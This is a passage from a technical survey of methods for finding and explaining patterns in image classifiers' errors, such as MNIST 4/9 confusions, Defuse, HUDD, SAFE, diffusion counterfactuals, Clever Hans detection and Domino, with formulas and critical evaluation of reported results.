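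In one of their examples, the classifier had mistaken a 4 for a 9. As the method moved the image towards 4, the top of the digit bent upwards at a $k$ of about 0.8, and the classifier's confidence in 4 rose sharply. This agrees with Nouri's suggestion that the closed or open top distinguishes the two digits. It is a single example from one network, but an analyst could apply the same test to the misread 9. If closing a small gap at the top corrected the error, the image would be a near miss that people can understand.

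Such a test can go wrong because a network may change its answer after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. To check for this, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred their counterfactual images, which removes most invisible changes. On MNIST, 99% of their images still had the intended class after blurring. Three other methods had changed the class every time before blurring, but only 61% to 79% of their images still had the intended class afterward.

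The method can also show when a mistake is understandable. In a collection of clothing images, a classifier mistook a coat for a shirt, and the counterfactual corrected this by removing a checked pattern, which many shirts in the collection have.

### Can people see what misled the network?

In an earlier study, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) asked people about the cause of an error without asking them to name the class. They gave an ImageNet classifier a simplified final layer that used about 39 features per class. For each misclassified photograph, they identified the feature that most favoured the wrong class over the right one. Setting this one feature to zero corrected the prediction in 5,673 cases, or 26% of all the errors.

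Five annotators viewed each of 1,330 such photographs, together with artificial pictures of two features. One feature was the one that most favoured the true class. The other had either caused the error or, as a control, been chosen at random. The annotators did not know the true or predicted class.

They found the misleading feature in 70.7% of the photographs and the random feature in 16.6%. In 60.1% of the photographs, they judged the misleading feature a better match than the feature of the true class. The network had therefore usually responded to something that people could also see.

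This does not show that people would confuse the classes. One of the misleading features was a red tip, which the network had apparently learned to associate with maracas. A person can see a red tip in a photograph of something else without mistaking the object for maracas. The study also left out the 74% of errors that had no single responsible feature, and the classifier's accuracy was only 57.65%, so the result does not directly apply to the few errors of an accurate digit classifier.

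### Is the model at fault?

If people disagree about a digit that the network got wrong, there is a good case that the error is not a flaw in the network. Suppose many handwritten digits have the same shape, but the writers meant 60% of them as fours and 40% as nines. A classifier that has to name one digit does best by always answering 4, and it will be wrong on 40% of them. More training can't help, because nothing in the pixels separates the two kinds. For this reason, Weiss and colleagues advise against adding truly ambiguous images when choosing new training examples to improve a model.

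Ambiguity does not excuse every error on such images. If people are divided 90 to 10, the network may predict the class chosen by the 10 percent. Its border between the classes may also lie outside the ambiguous region. Weiss and colleagues point out that the network then misclassifies the clear images between the border and that region, and that more examples of those images would improve it. An analyst who sees a few ambiguous digits in a group and dismisses the whole group as unavoidable could miss these correctable errors. Many networks can also make the same error on an image that people find clear.

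Even when nobody could know which digit the writer meant, a classifier can give both 4 and 9 a substantial probability. If people are evenly divided over an image, a probability of 0.98 for either digit is wrong. This error is partly due to the training labels, which assign every image exactly one digit with complete certainty.

The network's choice of digit and its probabilities are best judged separately. If people are evenly divided on both printed digits, the network's choice was excusable in both cases. Its probabilities for the misread 4 were also nearly right, apart from the 0.14 it gave to other digits, but its probabilities for the misread 9 were badly wrong. Those would be excusable only if almost everybody read the 9 as a 4, in which case the error would come from a mismatch between the digit the writer meant and the one they drew.

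### What the network should output

One answer is a split probability that matches how people divide. Pavlovic and colleagues score this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_c P_{\text{human}}(c)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{human}}(c)}{P_{\text{model}}(c)}$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If people were evenly divided between 4 and 9 on both printed digits, the network's score would be 0.15 for the misread 4 and 1.62 for the misread 9. On the disputed test images of the 2026 study, the LeNet averaged 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On the unanimous images, the kind of label made almost no difference.

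The network could also return two labels. With the rule "name every digit that has a probability of at least 0.2", it would correctly answer "4 or 9" for the misread 4. Weiss and colleagues tested how often the two most probable classes include the true one on their synthetic ambiguous digits. Networks trained only on ordinary digits managed this 64% of the time, and networks also trained on ambiguous digits did so 98% of the time. The extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary digits only from 97.4% to 97.0%. Because a generator supplied the true classes, these results show that networks can learn to name a pair, but not that people would name the same pair.

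The remaining option is abstention, where the network passes the image to a person instead of classifying it. This suits a bank, which can ask the customer. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a manual check, the network should abstain whenever its estimated chance of error exceeds 10%. That chance is 56% for the misread 4, so a person would check it.

For a truly ambiguous image, however, a second reader may be no better informed. Weiss and colleagues use the example of a scan for cancer. If the scan shows an implant that is rare in the training data, the system should refer it to an expert, who will recognise the implant. If the scan doesn't contain enough information, a reliable probability is more useful, because the patient can use it to decide about further tests. If the image isn't a scan at all, the system should reject it. Telling these situations apart takes more than one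 detector, because among the 16 they compared, those best at finding ambiguous images did worse on corrupted or invalid ones, and vice versa.

All three outputs fail on the misread 9 if they use the network's existing probabilities. The split would be 98 to 1, the list of labels would contain only the 4, and the estimated chance of error would be 2%, far too low to trigger abstention. Correcting this requires different training, for example on soft labels. Earlier work used around 50 readings per image, but Pavlovic and colleagues obtained their improvement with about six. Covering all 60,000 MNIST training images would still take 360,000 readings, so a developer would do better to start with the difficult images.

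## Other explanations built from errors alone

People need more than a few examples to judge what the images in a group share, and Zharov and colleagues could group only the errors their network made. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) instead generates new images that the classifier gets wrong. Other methods use only the existing errors but group them by different features, or alter each misclassified image until the classifier gets it right.

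### Generating more errors

Defuse relies on a variational autoencoder, the kind of generator that also produced the synthetic ambiguous digits. The short list of numbers that represents an image in such a network is its latent vector, which has ten entries for MNIST. The method has three steps:

1. **Identification.** The program encodes every training image, changes its latent vector slightly at random, decodes the result and runs the classifier on it. It keeps the new image if the prediction differs from the original image's label.
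2. **Distillation.** The program fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the latent vectors of the kept images, and each Gaussian is a cluster. The fitting procedure infers the number of clusters from the data, up to a limit of 100. Clusters with a weight of less than 1% drop out.
3. **Correction.** People label the clusters, and the classifier trains further on images sampled from them.

"Distillation" here means condensing many errors into a few groups. Unlike in YASENN, no student learns to imitate the classifier.

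For MNIST, the random change in the first step comes from a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 50, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The published pseudocode adds these values directly, which would raise all ten numbers by about 0.5 with very little randomness. Anyone implementing it should check whether to subtract the mean first.

Slack and colleagues want clusters in which the classifier is mostly wrong. They define a "misclassification region" as a set $A$ of images whose latent vectors lie within a fixed distance of some centre, provided that

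$$\frac{|\{x \in A : o(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|A|} > \rho$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction, $o(x)$ is the correct label and $\rho$ is 0.5. The left side is the error rate of the group. Defuse therefore starts from errors alone but ends with failure groups, although their error rates apply to generated images and not to real handwriting.

To estimate this rate, five workers label each of ten images from a cluster, and the majority label is used for each image. If that label differs from the classifier's prediction for more than half of the images, the cluster counts as a region and all its images receive the same label. Ten images give only a rough estimate, so a cluster with a true error rate of 40% would pass about one time in six. For the traffic signs, which come in 43 types, Slack and colleagues judged the clusters themselves.

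| | MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions found | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy on region images, before correction | 29.1% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| After training on individually labelled errors | 58.3% | 65.4% | not tested |
| After Defuse | 96.4% | 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Test accuracy, before correction | 98.3% | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| Test accuracy, after Defuse | 99.1% | 92.8% | 97.7% |

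The regions are easy to describe. One contained thin sixes that the MNIST classifier labeled as 1, and another contained certain 50 km/h signs that the traffic sign classifier labeled as 80 km/h.

The region images for training and testing came from the same Gaussians and the same autoencoder, so the gains on them show that the classifier learned to handle these generated images, but not that it handles real thin sixes better. The higher test accuracy on MNIST probably comes from the additional training in general, since training on individually labelled errors also raised it to 99.1%. On the traffic signs, accuracy fell by one percentage point, as errors on the roughly 6,300 test images rose from about 80 to about 145.

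Some regions may also consist of two-class images. On average, 78.9% of the workers agreed with the majority on MNIST images inside the regions, compared with 87.2% on generated images outside them. For house numbers, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%. Slack and colleagues conclude that the region images tend to be more ambiguous, but the standard errors are large, and the MNIST difference could easily be due to chance. If the images are ambiguous, giving a whole region one label trains the classifier to be certain about images that people disagree on.

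A change in the latent vector can also turn a 4 into a real 9, so people have to check the labels. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2026), try to prevent such changes. They use a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they steer the image towards a wrong prediction and, using a model that compares pictures with text, towards the name of its intended class. A standard ImageNet network misclassified 71.5% of the results, compared with 65.1% and 12.5% for two earlier diffusion methods. This rate still counts any image that did change class as an error. The method picks starting points with a predictor trained on both right and wrong classifications. It doesn't group its images, so it could replace only the first step of Defuse.

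### Grouping errors by what drove the prediction

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) present HUDD, a method that groups existing errors by the neurons that contributed most to the wrong prediction. They developed it with a supplier of car sensors. Automotive safety standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a system may fail, but looking through thousands of errors is impractical.

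HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the network. Each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'l}}\, R_l$$

Here $R_l$ is the relevance of neuron $l$ in one layer, and $z_{il}$ is the contribution to it from neuron $i$ in the layer below. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The relevance values of a layer form a heatmap. Unlike an activation, a relevance value shows how much a neuron's response mattered for the prediction.

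For each layer, HUDD scales the heatmaps to a common range and computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of errors. Hierarchical clustering then starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. To decide when to stop, HUDD computes

$$W = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j}{n}\, d_j$$

where $k$ is the number of clusters, $n_j$ the size of cluster $j$, $n$ the number of errors and $d_j$ the average distance between two images in the cluster. $W$ falls as $k$ grows. HUDD chooses the number of clusters at the knee of the curve, beyond which more clusters barely lower $W$, and then keeps the layer with the lowest $W$.

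The division by $k$ distorts this last comparison. The sum is already a weighted average, because the shares $n_j/n$ add up to 1. If one layer gives 10 clusters and another gives 20 equally tight ones, the second gets half the score. HUDD therefore favours layers that split the errors into many clusters.

One cluster of a gaze detector's errors contained images of eyes looking straight ahead. The detector had eight classes, such as "top left" and "top centre", but none for the middle, so it assigned these images to various wrong classes. Like the YASENN group of fours and nines, this cluster combines errors with different predictions. It also suggests adding the missing class as a remedy.

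### Grouping errors by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's layers, which a company that bought its classifier may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which doesn't need that access because it groups errors by their appearance. VGG16, a separate network already trained on ImageNet, turns each misclassified image into 512 features. Principal component analysis then reduces these to the 256 combinations that vary most.

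The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, looks for dense areas. An image is a core point if at least a minimum number of images lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Neighbouring core points and the images around them form a cluster, and the algorithm discards isolated images as noise. To set $\epsilon$, SAFE sorts the images by the distance to their nearest neighbour and takes the value at which this distance starts to rise sharply. It then tries several minimum numbers and keeps the one with the best silhouette index, which for a single image is

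$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the image's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters. The number of clusters follows from these settings. In one example the minimum was nine, so a rare kind of error with only a few images could disappear as noise.

The two methods ran on the same classification tasks. The SAFE figures are medians over ten trained copies of each network.

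| Task | Test accuracy | Errors | HUDD clusters | SAFE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 5,371 | 16 | 25 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 506 | 14 | 26 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 1,580 | 17 | 24 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 838 | 14 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 2,317 | 20 | 9 |

The number of groups depends on the method. HUDD divided the eyeglasses errors into 14 groups, while SAFE typically produced two. The images are real photographs with no record of what caused each error, so nobody can tell which number is closer to the truth.

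An engineer who views five images from each of HUDD's 16 gaze-direction clusters looks at 80 images instead of 5,371. To test whether five are enough, Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to pick from a list what the images in a cluster had in common. 89% were right with five images and 74% with fifteen. The difference was not statistically significant, so the extra images brought no visible benefit.

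The first three tasks used simulated images, for which the exact angles of the head and gaze are known. Both teams listed risky values in advance, such as the borders between gaze directions. They counted a cluster as explained if a listed parameter varied at most half as much within the cluster as in the whole error set and its average there was close to a risky value. Across the three tasks, the share of explained clusters was 87%, 57% and 88% for HUDD and 86%, 100% and 90% for SAFE.

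The second condition is lenient, however. An average gaze angle counts as "close" to a risky value if it is within a quarter of the distance between neighbouring risky values. Because this applies on both sides of each risky value, half of the range qualifies, and a random average gaze angle would have an even chance of meeting the condition. Comparing the clusters with random groups of errors, as Halimi and colleagues did for X-rays, would show how much the clustering contributed.

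Both methods also use their clusters to choose new images for retraining. HUDD raised accuracy at classifying eyes as open or closed from 88.03% to 94.41%, and SAFE raised it to 96.29%, but training on randomly chosen new images raised it to 92.33%. Across all the networks, including one that locates points on a face, HUDD's advantage over random choice was 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points and SAFE's was 0.5 to 5.3. These margins may be too high, because the teams measured accuracy on the same test set whose errors they had used to choose the images.

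*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), a later study, provides better evidence for the clusters themselves. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly set camera, and compared 99 combinations of features and clustering algorithms. The best combinations found 96.7% of the causes, and on average 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause. They also worked when a cause affected fewer than 10% of the errors. The best single combination used features from a pretrained network, as SAFE does, rather than HUDD's heatmaps. However, causes like poor lighting are visible in the image, which favours methods that group images by appearance.

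These experiments use old components. Most of the classifiers are based on AlexNet, a 2012 design, and VGG16 dates from 2014. A current pretrained network could replace VGG16 without any other change to SAFE.

### Changing an image until the error disappears

A cluster shows which errors are similar, but people still have to guess the cause. A counterfactual image suggests a cause by showing a change that would have corrected the prediction. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, divide a picture into segments and search for a small set whose removal changes the predicted class. Removing segments can expose a misleading object, but it can't show that something is missing, such as the stroke that would close the top of a 9.

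Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, can add things as well. Starting from the original image $x$, they look for a new image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda_c\, L(f(x'), y') + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ assigns $x'$ to the desired class $y'$, and the second is small when $x'$ is close to $x$. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ set the balance between the two terms. When the goal is to explain an error, $y'$ is the true class.

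Following the classifier's gradient alone often produces changes too small to see. Farid and colleagues therefore add noise to a compressed version of the image and let a diffusion model remove it, steered by the gradient. The diffusion model also provides an estimate of which changes would make the image look more like the desired class. The program ignores the classifier's gradient wherever its direction differs from that estimate by more than a set angle. In a test on ImageNet, 84.4% of the images reached the desired class. The method is meant to find the smallest change, but its changes were larger than those of two earlier methods.

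Farid and colleagues applied this to the errors of a ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and noticed three patterns. The network misclassified young bald eagles, whose heads have not yet turned white. It also classified painted wooden spoons as maracas and closed-toe sandals as running shoes. People found these patterns by looking at the altered images, with no clustering step, so they may have missed others.

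They then checked whether the patterns hold beyond the original examples. They first tried to create test images with an image-editing model, but it often failed to follow the instructions, so they collected 50 new images for each pattern from the internet instead. The network misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals.

This is much stronger evidence than a few printed examples because it gives each description an error rate on images not used to find it. The result for sandals is the least certain, since with 50 images the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A matching set of adult eagles, plain spoons and open sandals would also show how much of the error rate comes from the described feature and how much from the class being hard to classify anyway.

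Finally, Farid and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on half of the new images and tested it on the other half. Error rates fell by 40% for eagles, 32% for spoons and 16% for sandals. These are probably percentage points, since each of the 25 test images counts for four points and all three figures are multiples of four. That would mean 10, 8 and 4 fewer errors. The test was not demanding, because the collection was small and the same search had found both halves. However, the test images were real photographs, unlike those in Defuse.

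### Sorting the failures of newer models

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examines 8,573 failures by 24 models that answer written questions about images, and assigns each failure to one of eleven causes, such as misreading an object's orientation. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which suggests that many failures depend more on the task than on the individual model. Because every failure had to be assigned a cause, some of the assignments may fit poorly.

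In *VIALS* (2026), a language model names the main reason for each wrong answer to questions about life-science images. It is given the question, the correct answer and the failed model's reasoning, but not the image. It is also instructed to prefer scientific mistakes over generic labels such as poor perception, so we can't tell from the counts how often perception was the problem. This approach won't work for MNIST errors because an ordinary image classifier doesn't write down any reasoning.

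*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) is closer to HUDD and SAFE because it derives the categories from the failures themselves, but it works on recorded sequences from autonomous systems instead of single images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers image classifiers and uses a vision-language model to describe each cluster, but it clusters correct predictions together with the errors.

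### Comparison with the layer trees

| Method | What it groups | Network internals | New images | Pattern checked on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer trees (YASENN) | Existing errors, by code | Activations of every layer before the last | None | No |
| Defuse | Generated errors, by latent vector | None for grouping | Many variants of training images | Only on images from the same generator |
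| HUDD | Existing errors, by heatmap | Relevance values in one layer | None generated for grouping | No, new images serve for retraining |
| SAFE | Existing errors, by appearance | None | None generated for grouping | No, new images serve for retraining |
| Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations | Nothing, people look for patterns | Gradients | An altered copy of each error | Yes, on 50 photographs per pattern |

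The layer trees and HUDD both assume that errors with the same cause leave similar traces inside the network. Pretrained features succeeded in the 2023 comparison, which shows that such traces are unnecessary when the cause is plainly visible in the images. The traces could still matter for two nines that look alike but are misclassified for different reasons. Testing this would require creating errors caused by the network's processing rather than by the appearance of the images.

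An analyst could also combine the methods by grouping the MNIST errors with layer trees, then using counterfactual images to test whether closing or opening the top of the digit corrects most of the group. If it does, "fours and nines with a half-closed top" becomes a description that other people can apply to new handwriting. The analyst could then collect 50 such digits and count the network's errors to get the error rate that the YASENN group lacks.

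## Comparing errors with correct predictions

An analyst can find out how often the network fails on a certain shape by collecting new digits or by using the 9,810 test digits that the network classified correctly. A fit to only the misclassified digits gives a group's share of all errors, but not the chance of an error within the group.

### From the share of errors to the chance of error

The two quantities are linked because there are two ways to calculate the probability that an image is both an error and in the group. One is $P(\text{group} \mid \text{error})\,P(\text{error})$, and the other is $P(\text{error} \mid \text{group})\,P(\text{group})$. Setting them equal and dividing by $P(\text{group})$ gives Bayes' rule:

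$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{group}) = \frac{P(\text{group} \mid \text{error})\,P(\text{error})}{P(\text{group})}$$

A group's error rate equals its error coverage (the share of all errors that fall in the group) times the base error rate, divided by the group's share of all images. A fit to only the errors gives the coverage, and the base error rate is one minus the accuracy. The group's share of all images can't be worked out from the errors alone.

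Suppose that 30 of the 190 errors fall in a group. The table shows two possibilities for the rest of the test set.

| | Narrow group | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the group | 30 | 30 |
| All images in the group | 60 | 1,500 |
| Share of all errors | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of all images | 0.6% | 15% |
| Error rate | 50% | 2% |

The two groups contain the same 30 errors, but the network misclassifies half of the narrow group, while its error rate on the broad group is almost the same as the base rate of 1.9%. A description such as "written with a thin pen" might fit all 30 errors and still be useless, because it also fits 1,470 digits that the network classifies correctly.

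An analyst can tell these cases apart by checking a random sample of 100 of the 9,810 correct images. The sample would contain about 15 images from the broad group and usually none from the narrow one. If it contains none, the analyst can be fairly confident that at most 3% of the correct images belong to the group, and therefore that the group's error rate is at least 9%. A more exact estimate requires a larger sample.

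*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) reports figures for a classifier that detects effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The classifier got 12.6% of the images labelled "no effusion" wrong, and 55.4% of these errors were anterior-posterior images, which are usually less clear than standard X-rays but don't require the patient to stand. Such images made up 38.2% of all the images with this label, so their error rate was 0.554 × 0.126 / 0.382, or 18.3%, compared with 9.1% for the other images. The classifier was thus twice as likely to fail on anterior-posterior images, but it still got more than 80% of them right. Someone who saw only the errors would miss these correct predictions and might conclude that the classifier fails on anterior-posterior images in general.

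### Why not send every image through the trees?

The layer trees can give any image a code, so an analyst could run all 10,000 test digits through trees fitted to the errors and count the correctly classified images that receive the group's code. This count is hard to interpret because the splits were fitted only to separate errors from other errors. Every correctly classified image lands in some leaf of each tree, whether or not it resembles the errors there.

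In the YASENN paper, the network classified a 9 as a 4 with high confidence. If that image's activations resemble those of an ordinary 4, most of the roughly 980 fours in the test set could receive the same code. With 30 errors and 970 correct fours, the code would have an error rate of 3%. That rate would be accurate for the code but misleading for "digits that look like both a 4 and a 9", because nearly all the images with the code would be clear fours.

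Zharov and colleagues' limit on distillation error would remove some of these fours, since trees fitted to errors may predict the logits of a clear 4 badly. But the error rate would then depend on the limit. It would be 10% if 270 correctly classified images remain and 50% if 30 remain. An analyst could therefore get almost any error rate by adjusting the limit after seeing the result.

It is safer to count the images that fit a description of the error pattern. A reviewer looks at a random sample of fours and nines, without knowing which ones the network got wrong, and marks those that look like both digits. The error rate among the marked images then applies to the description, which is what people will remember and act on.

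### Right answers for a bad reason

A classifier can also label an image correctly because of something unrelated to its class. These images never enter the error set, so a method that uses only errors cannot group them.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The researchers computed a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that HUDD applies to errors. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

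The researchers confirmed that the tag affected the older classifier's predictions by editing pictures in two ways. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the network's hardly changed. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

To avoid studying heatmaps one at a time, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which clusters the heatmaps of a whole class. It connects similar heatmaps and looks for groups with few connections between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these connections indicate how many groups there are. For horses, SpRAy found four groups: pictures where the classifier relied on the horse and rider, pictures where it relied on hurdles and other riding equipment, and upright and landscape pictures, in separate groups, where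 it relied on the tag.

The same analysis showed that the deep network had learned to use image padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) later released programs for such analyses in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* and report needing these programs to find biased reasoning in networks trained on ImageNet.

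The errors could give only a weak hint that the classifier relies on the source tag. Such a classifier should miss more of the horses without a tag, so untagged pictures would be over-represented among the errors. But about 80% of the horse pictures have no tag, so even if every missed horse lacked one, their share would rise only from 80% to 100%, which is easy to overlook. If every horse in the test set had a tag, there might be no errors to study.

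### Predicting failure from readable features

Some methods look for what separates misclassified images from correctly classified ones. The first methods described here date from 2020 and 2022 and are now of historical interest, but later methods build on the same ideas.

The method of Singla and colleagues, which they call Barlow, fits a shallow decision tree, as YASENN does. But while YASENN's trees predict the network's logits, Barlow's tree predicts whether the network is wrong. Its inputs are features from a separate network that its developers had trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Features of such robust networks are easier to understand, because exaggerating one in a picture usually produces something recognisable. The method has four steps:

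1. Take all images with one label, to study the members of a class that the network misses, or all images with one prediction, to study false alarms.
2. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the network is wrong.
3. Fit a tree of depth three or less that predicts failure from these features.
4. Report the leaves whose error rate exceeds the base rate by a set margin and whose error coverage is above a set minimum.

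A tree with a single split produced the group of purses without a visible buckle, which had an error rate of 41.8% and error coverage of 64%. The error rate for the other purses was 21%.

As a predictor, this tree is useless. Most purses in both leaves are classified correctly, so its best guess is always that the network is right. Singla and colleagues therefore score a tree by its average leaf error rate,

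$$ALER = \sum_{l} ER(C_l) \times EC(C_l)$$

where $C_l$ is the set of images in leaf $l$. This is the error rate that one would find, on average, in the leaf of a randomly chosen error. For the purses it is 0.418 × 0.641 + 0.210 × 0.359, or 0.343, compared with a base rate of 0.309. A tree that separated right from wrong perfectly would score 1.

Grouping by prediction revealed a similar dependence on dog collars. The network was wrong on 20.9% of the images it classified as Rhodesian Ridgebacks. The error rate was 31.8% among those without a visible collar, which implies about 16% for the rest. In 90% of the ImageNet classes when grouped by label, and 65% when grouped by prediction, the top-ranked leaf of a depth-three tree had an error rate at least ten percentage points above the base rate and covered more than a fifth of the errors.

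The researchers used training images for this because ImageNet has about 1,300 per class, but only 50 validation images. Yu and colleagues argue that errors on training images are much less useful for predicting how a network will do on new ones, since it may fit its training data almost perfectly. This network had clearly not memorised its training images of purses, but its error rates on new purse images could still differ.

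Jain and colleagues separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones with a single flat boundary per class. They use CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that an image lies close to a caption that fits it. A linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points, fits the boundary to the image embeddings. The direction perpendicular to the boundary leads from easy images to hard ones. Because captions lie in the same space, the researchers can also search a list of them for the one that points furthest in the hard direction.

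In one test, the researchers trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using mostly old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the boundary marked as errors. Another test used 20 broad classes, each with one subclass that was rare in training, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. In 80% of the classes, the caption furthest in the hard direction named the rare subclass.

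The method also tests whether the errors have a pattern. If they are scattered, no boundary will predict them on new images. Jain and colleagues varied the correlation between age and gender in the training images, and the boundary predicted errors better when the correlation was stronger. Trees fitted only to errors cannot test for a pattern, because they produce groups whenever the logits vary enough.

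The researchers acknowledge that a single boundary can capture only the most prominent failure in a class. The method also needs many errors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network was 93% accurate. The researchers thought this left too few errors, so they used a weaker network for their main experiment. The digit classifier in the YASENN experiment was 98.1% accurate and would make only about 19 errors per class. Using the method there would also require giving errors and correct images equal weight, because a boundary that classified every image as correct would be right 98.1% of the time.

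### Modelling appearance, label and prediction together

Domino, the 2022 method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, looks for several groups at once. It computes an embedding $z_i$ for each image with CLIP or a similar model, then assumes that the images come from $k$ groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$. Each group has a typical region of embeddings and typical frequencies of labels $y$ and predictions $\hat{y}$. The program adjusts the groups until they make the data as probable as possible, by maximising

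$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of labels and predictions relative to appearance. Suppose a 9 that the network classifies as a 4 could belong to either of two equally large groups. Group A contains clear nines, all labeled 9, and the network classifies 2% of them as 4. In group B, 60% of the digits have the label 9 and 60% have the prediction 4. The image's appearance is five times as typical of A as of B. If $\gamma$ is 0, only appearance counts, and the image belongs to A with a probability of 0.83. If $\gamma$ is 1, A scores 5 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.1 and B scores 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the image belongs to B with a probability of 0.78.

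The formula treats label and prediction as independent within a group, which affects groups whose errors go in both directions. If half the images in a group are fours read as 9 and half are nines read as 4, each label and each prediction has a probability of 0.5, so with $\gamma = 1$ they contribute a factor of 0.25 per image. Splitting the group by direction raises this factor to 1, while halving the group's size introduces a factor of only 0.5. The formula therefore favors the split unless something else outweighs this gain. The errors-only fit found groups with both directions because the layer trees don't use the labels, and Domino would tend to split such groups.

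To test such methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contains a dataset, a classifier and at least one known failure group. They planted these groups using the three common causes from their survey: rare subgroups, correlated features and wrong labels. In some cases they simulated the classifier's predictions, so that errors outside the planted group were random. Domino found the planted group in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Its developers warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

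The very simple method of dividing images by the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model on one kind of failure, in which a class in the photographs was correlated with an unrelated feature.

For grouping images, embeddings from separate pretrained models beat the classifier's own final-layer activations by nearly 15 percentage points in tests with trained photograph classifiers. The measure was the share of the top ten images that belonged to the planted group. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on an unrelated feature, presumably because it then has to represent that feature. Jain and colleagues also found a classifier's own activations less effective. Neither study tested YASENN's approach of combining several layers, so these results are a reason for caution about it but don't refute it.

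In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published a version of Domino that combines the embedding of each chest X-ray with those of its written report and its metadata, such as the direction from which the image was taken. Adding metadata to the images raised the average number of planted side views among the top ten images from 6.2 to 7.6. Metadata alone reached 9.1, which is less impressive than it looks because the metadata record the view. For the classifier that relied on medical devices, adding metadata raised the number from 5.7 to 6.4.

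They then explain a group by comparing it with correctly classified images of the same class. For every word $t$ in the reports or metadata, they compute

$$DS(t) = \mu_{\text{err}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

where $\mu_{\text{err}}$ is the word's average weight in the error group and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ its average weight in the correct reference images. The weight is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. Since both sets show the same condition, words that merely describe the condition largely cancel out. For the classifier that relied on devices, words such as "tube" and "line" stood out. In the experiment with wrong labels on front views, the word was "portable", which fits because portable machines take images from the front. Without any grouping, the most distinctive word was an uninformative "normal".

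### Groups of similar images with high loss

Domino encourages similar images to share a group, but it has no direct measure of how well a group holds together. The method of Yu and colleagues, called MCSD, adds one. It connects each image to its nearest neighbours in the space of embeddings and gives every image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise

$$\sum_{i} w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

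Here $l_i$ is the loss of image $i$, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. The link $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ sets how much each link counts, and the weights can sum to at most a fixed fraction of the number of images. The images with the highest weights form the group.

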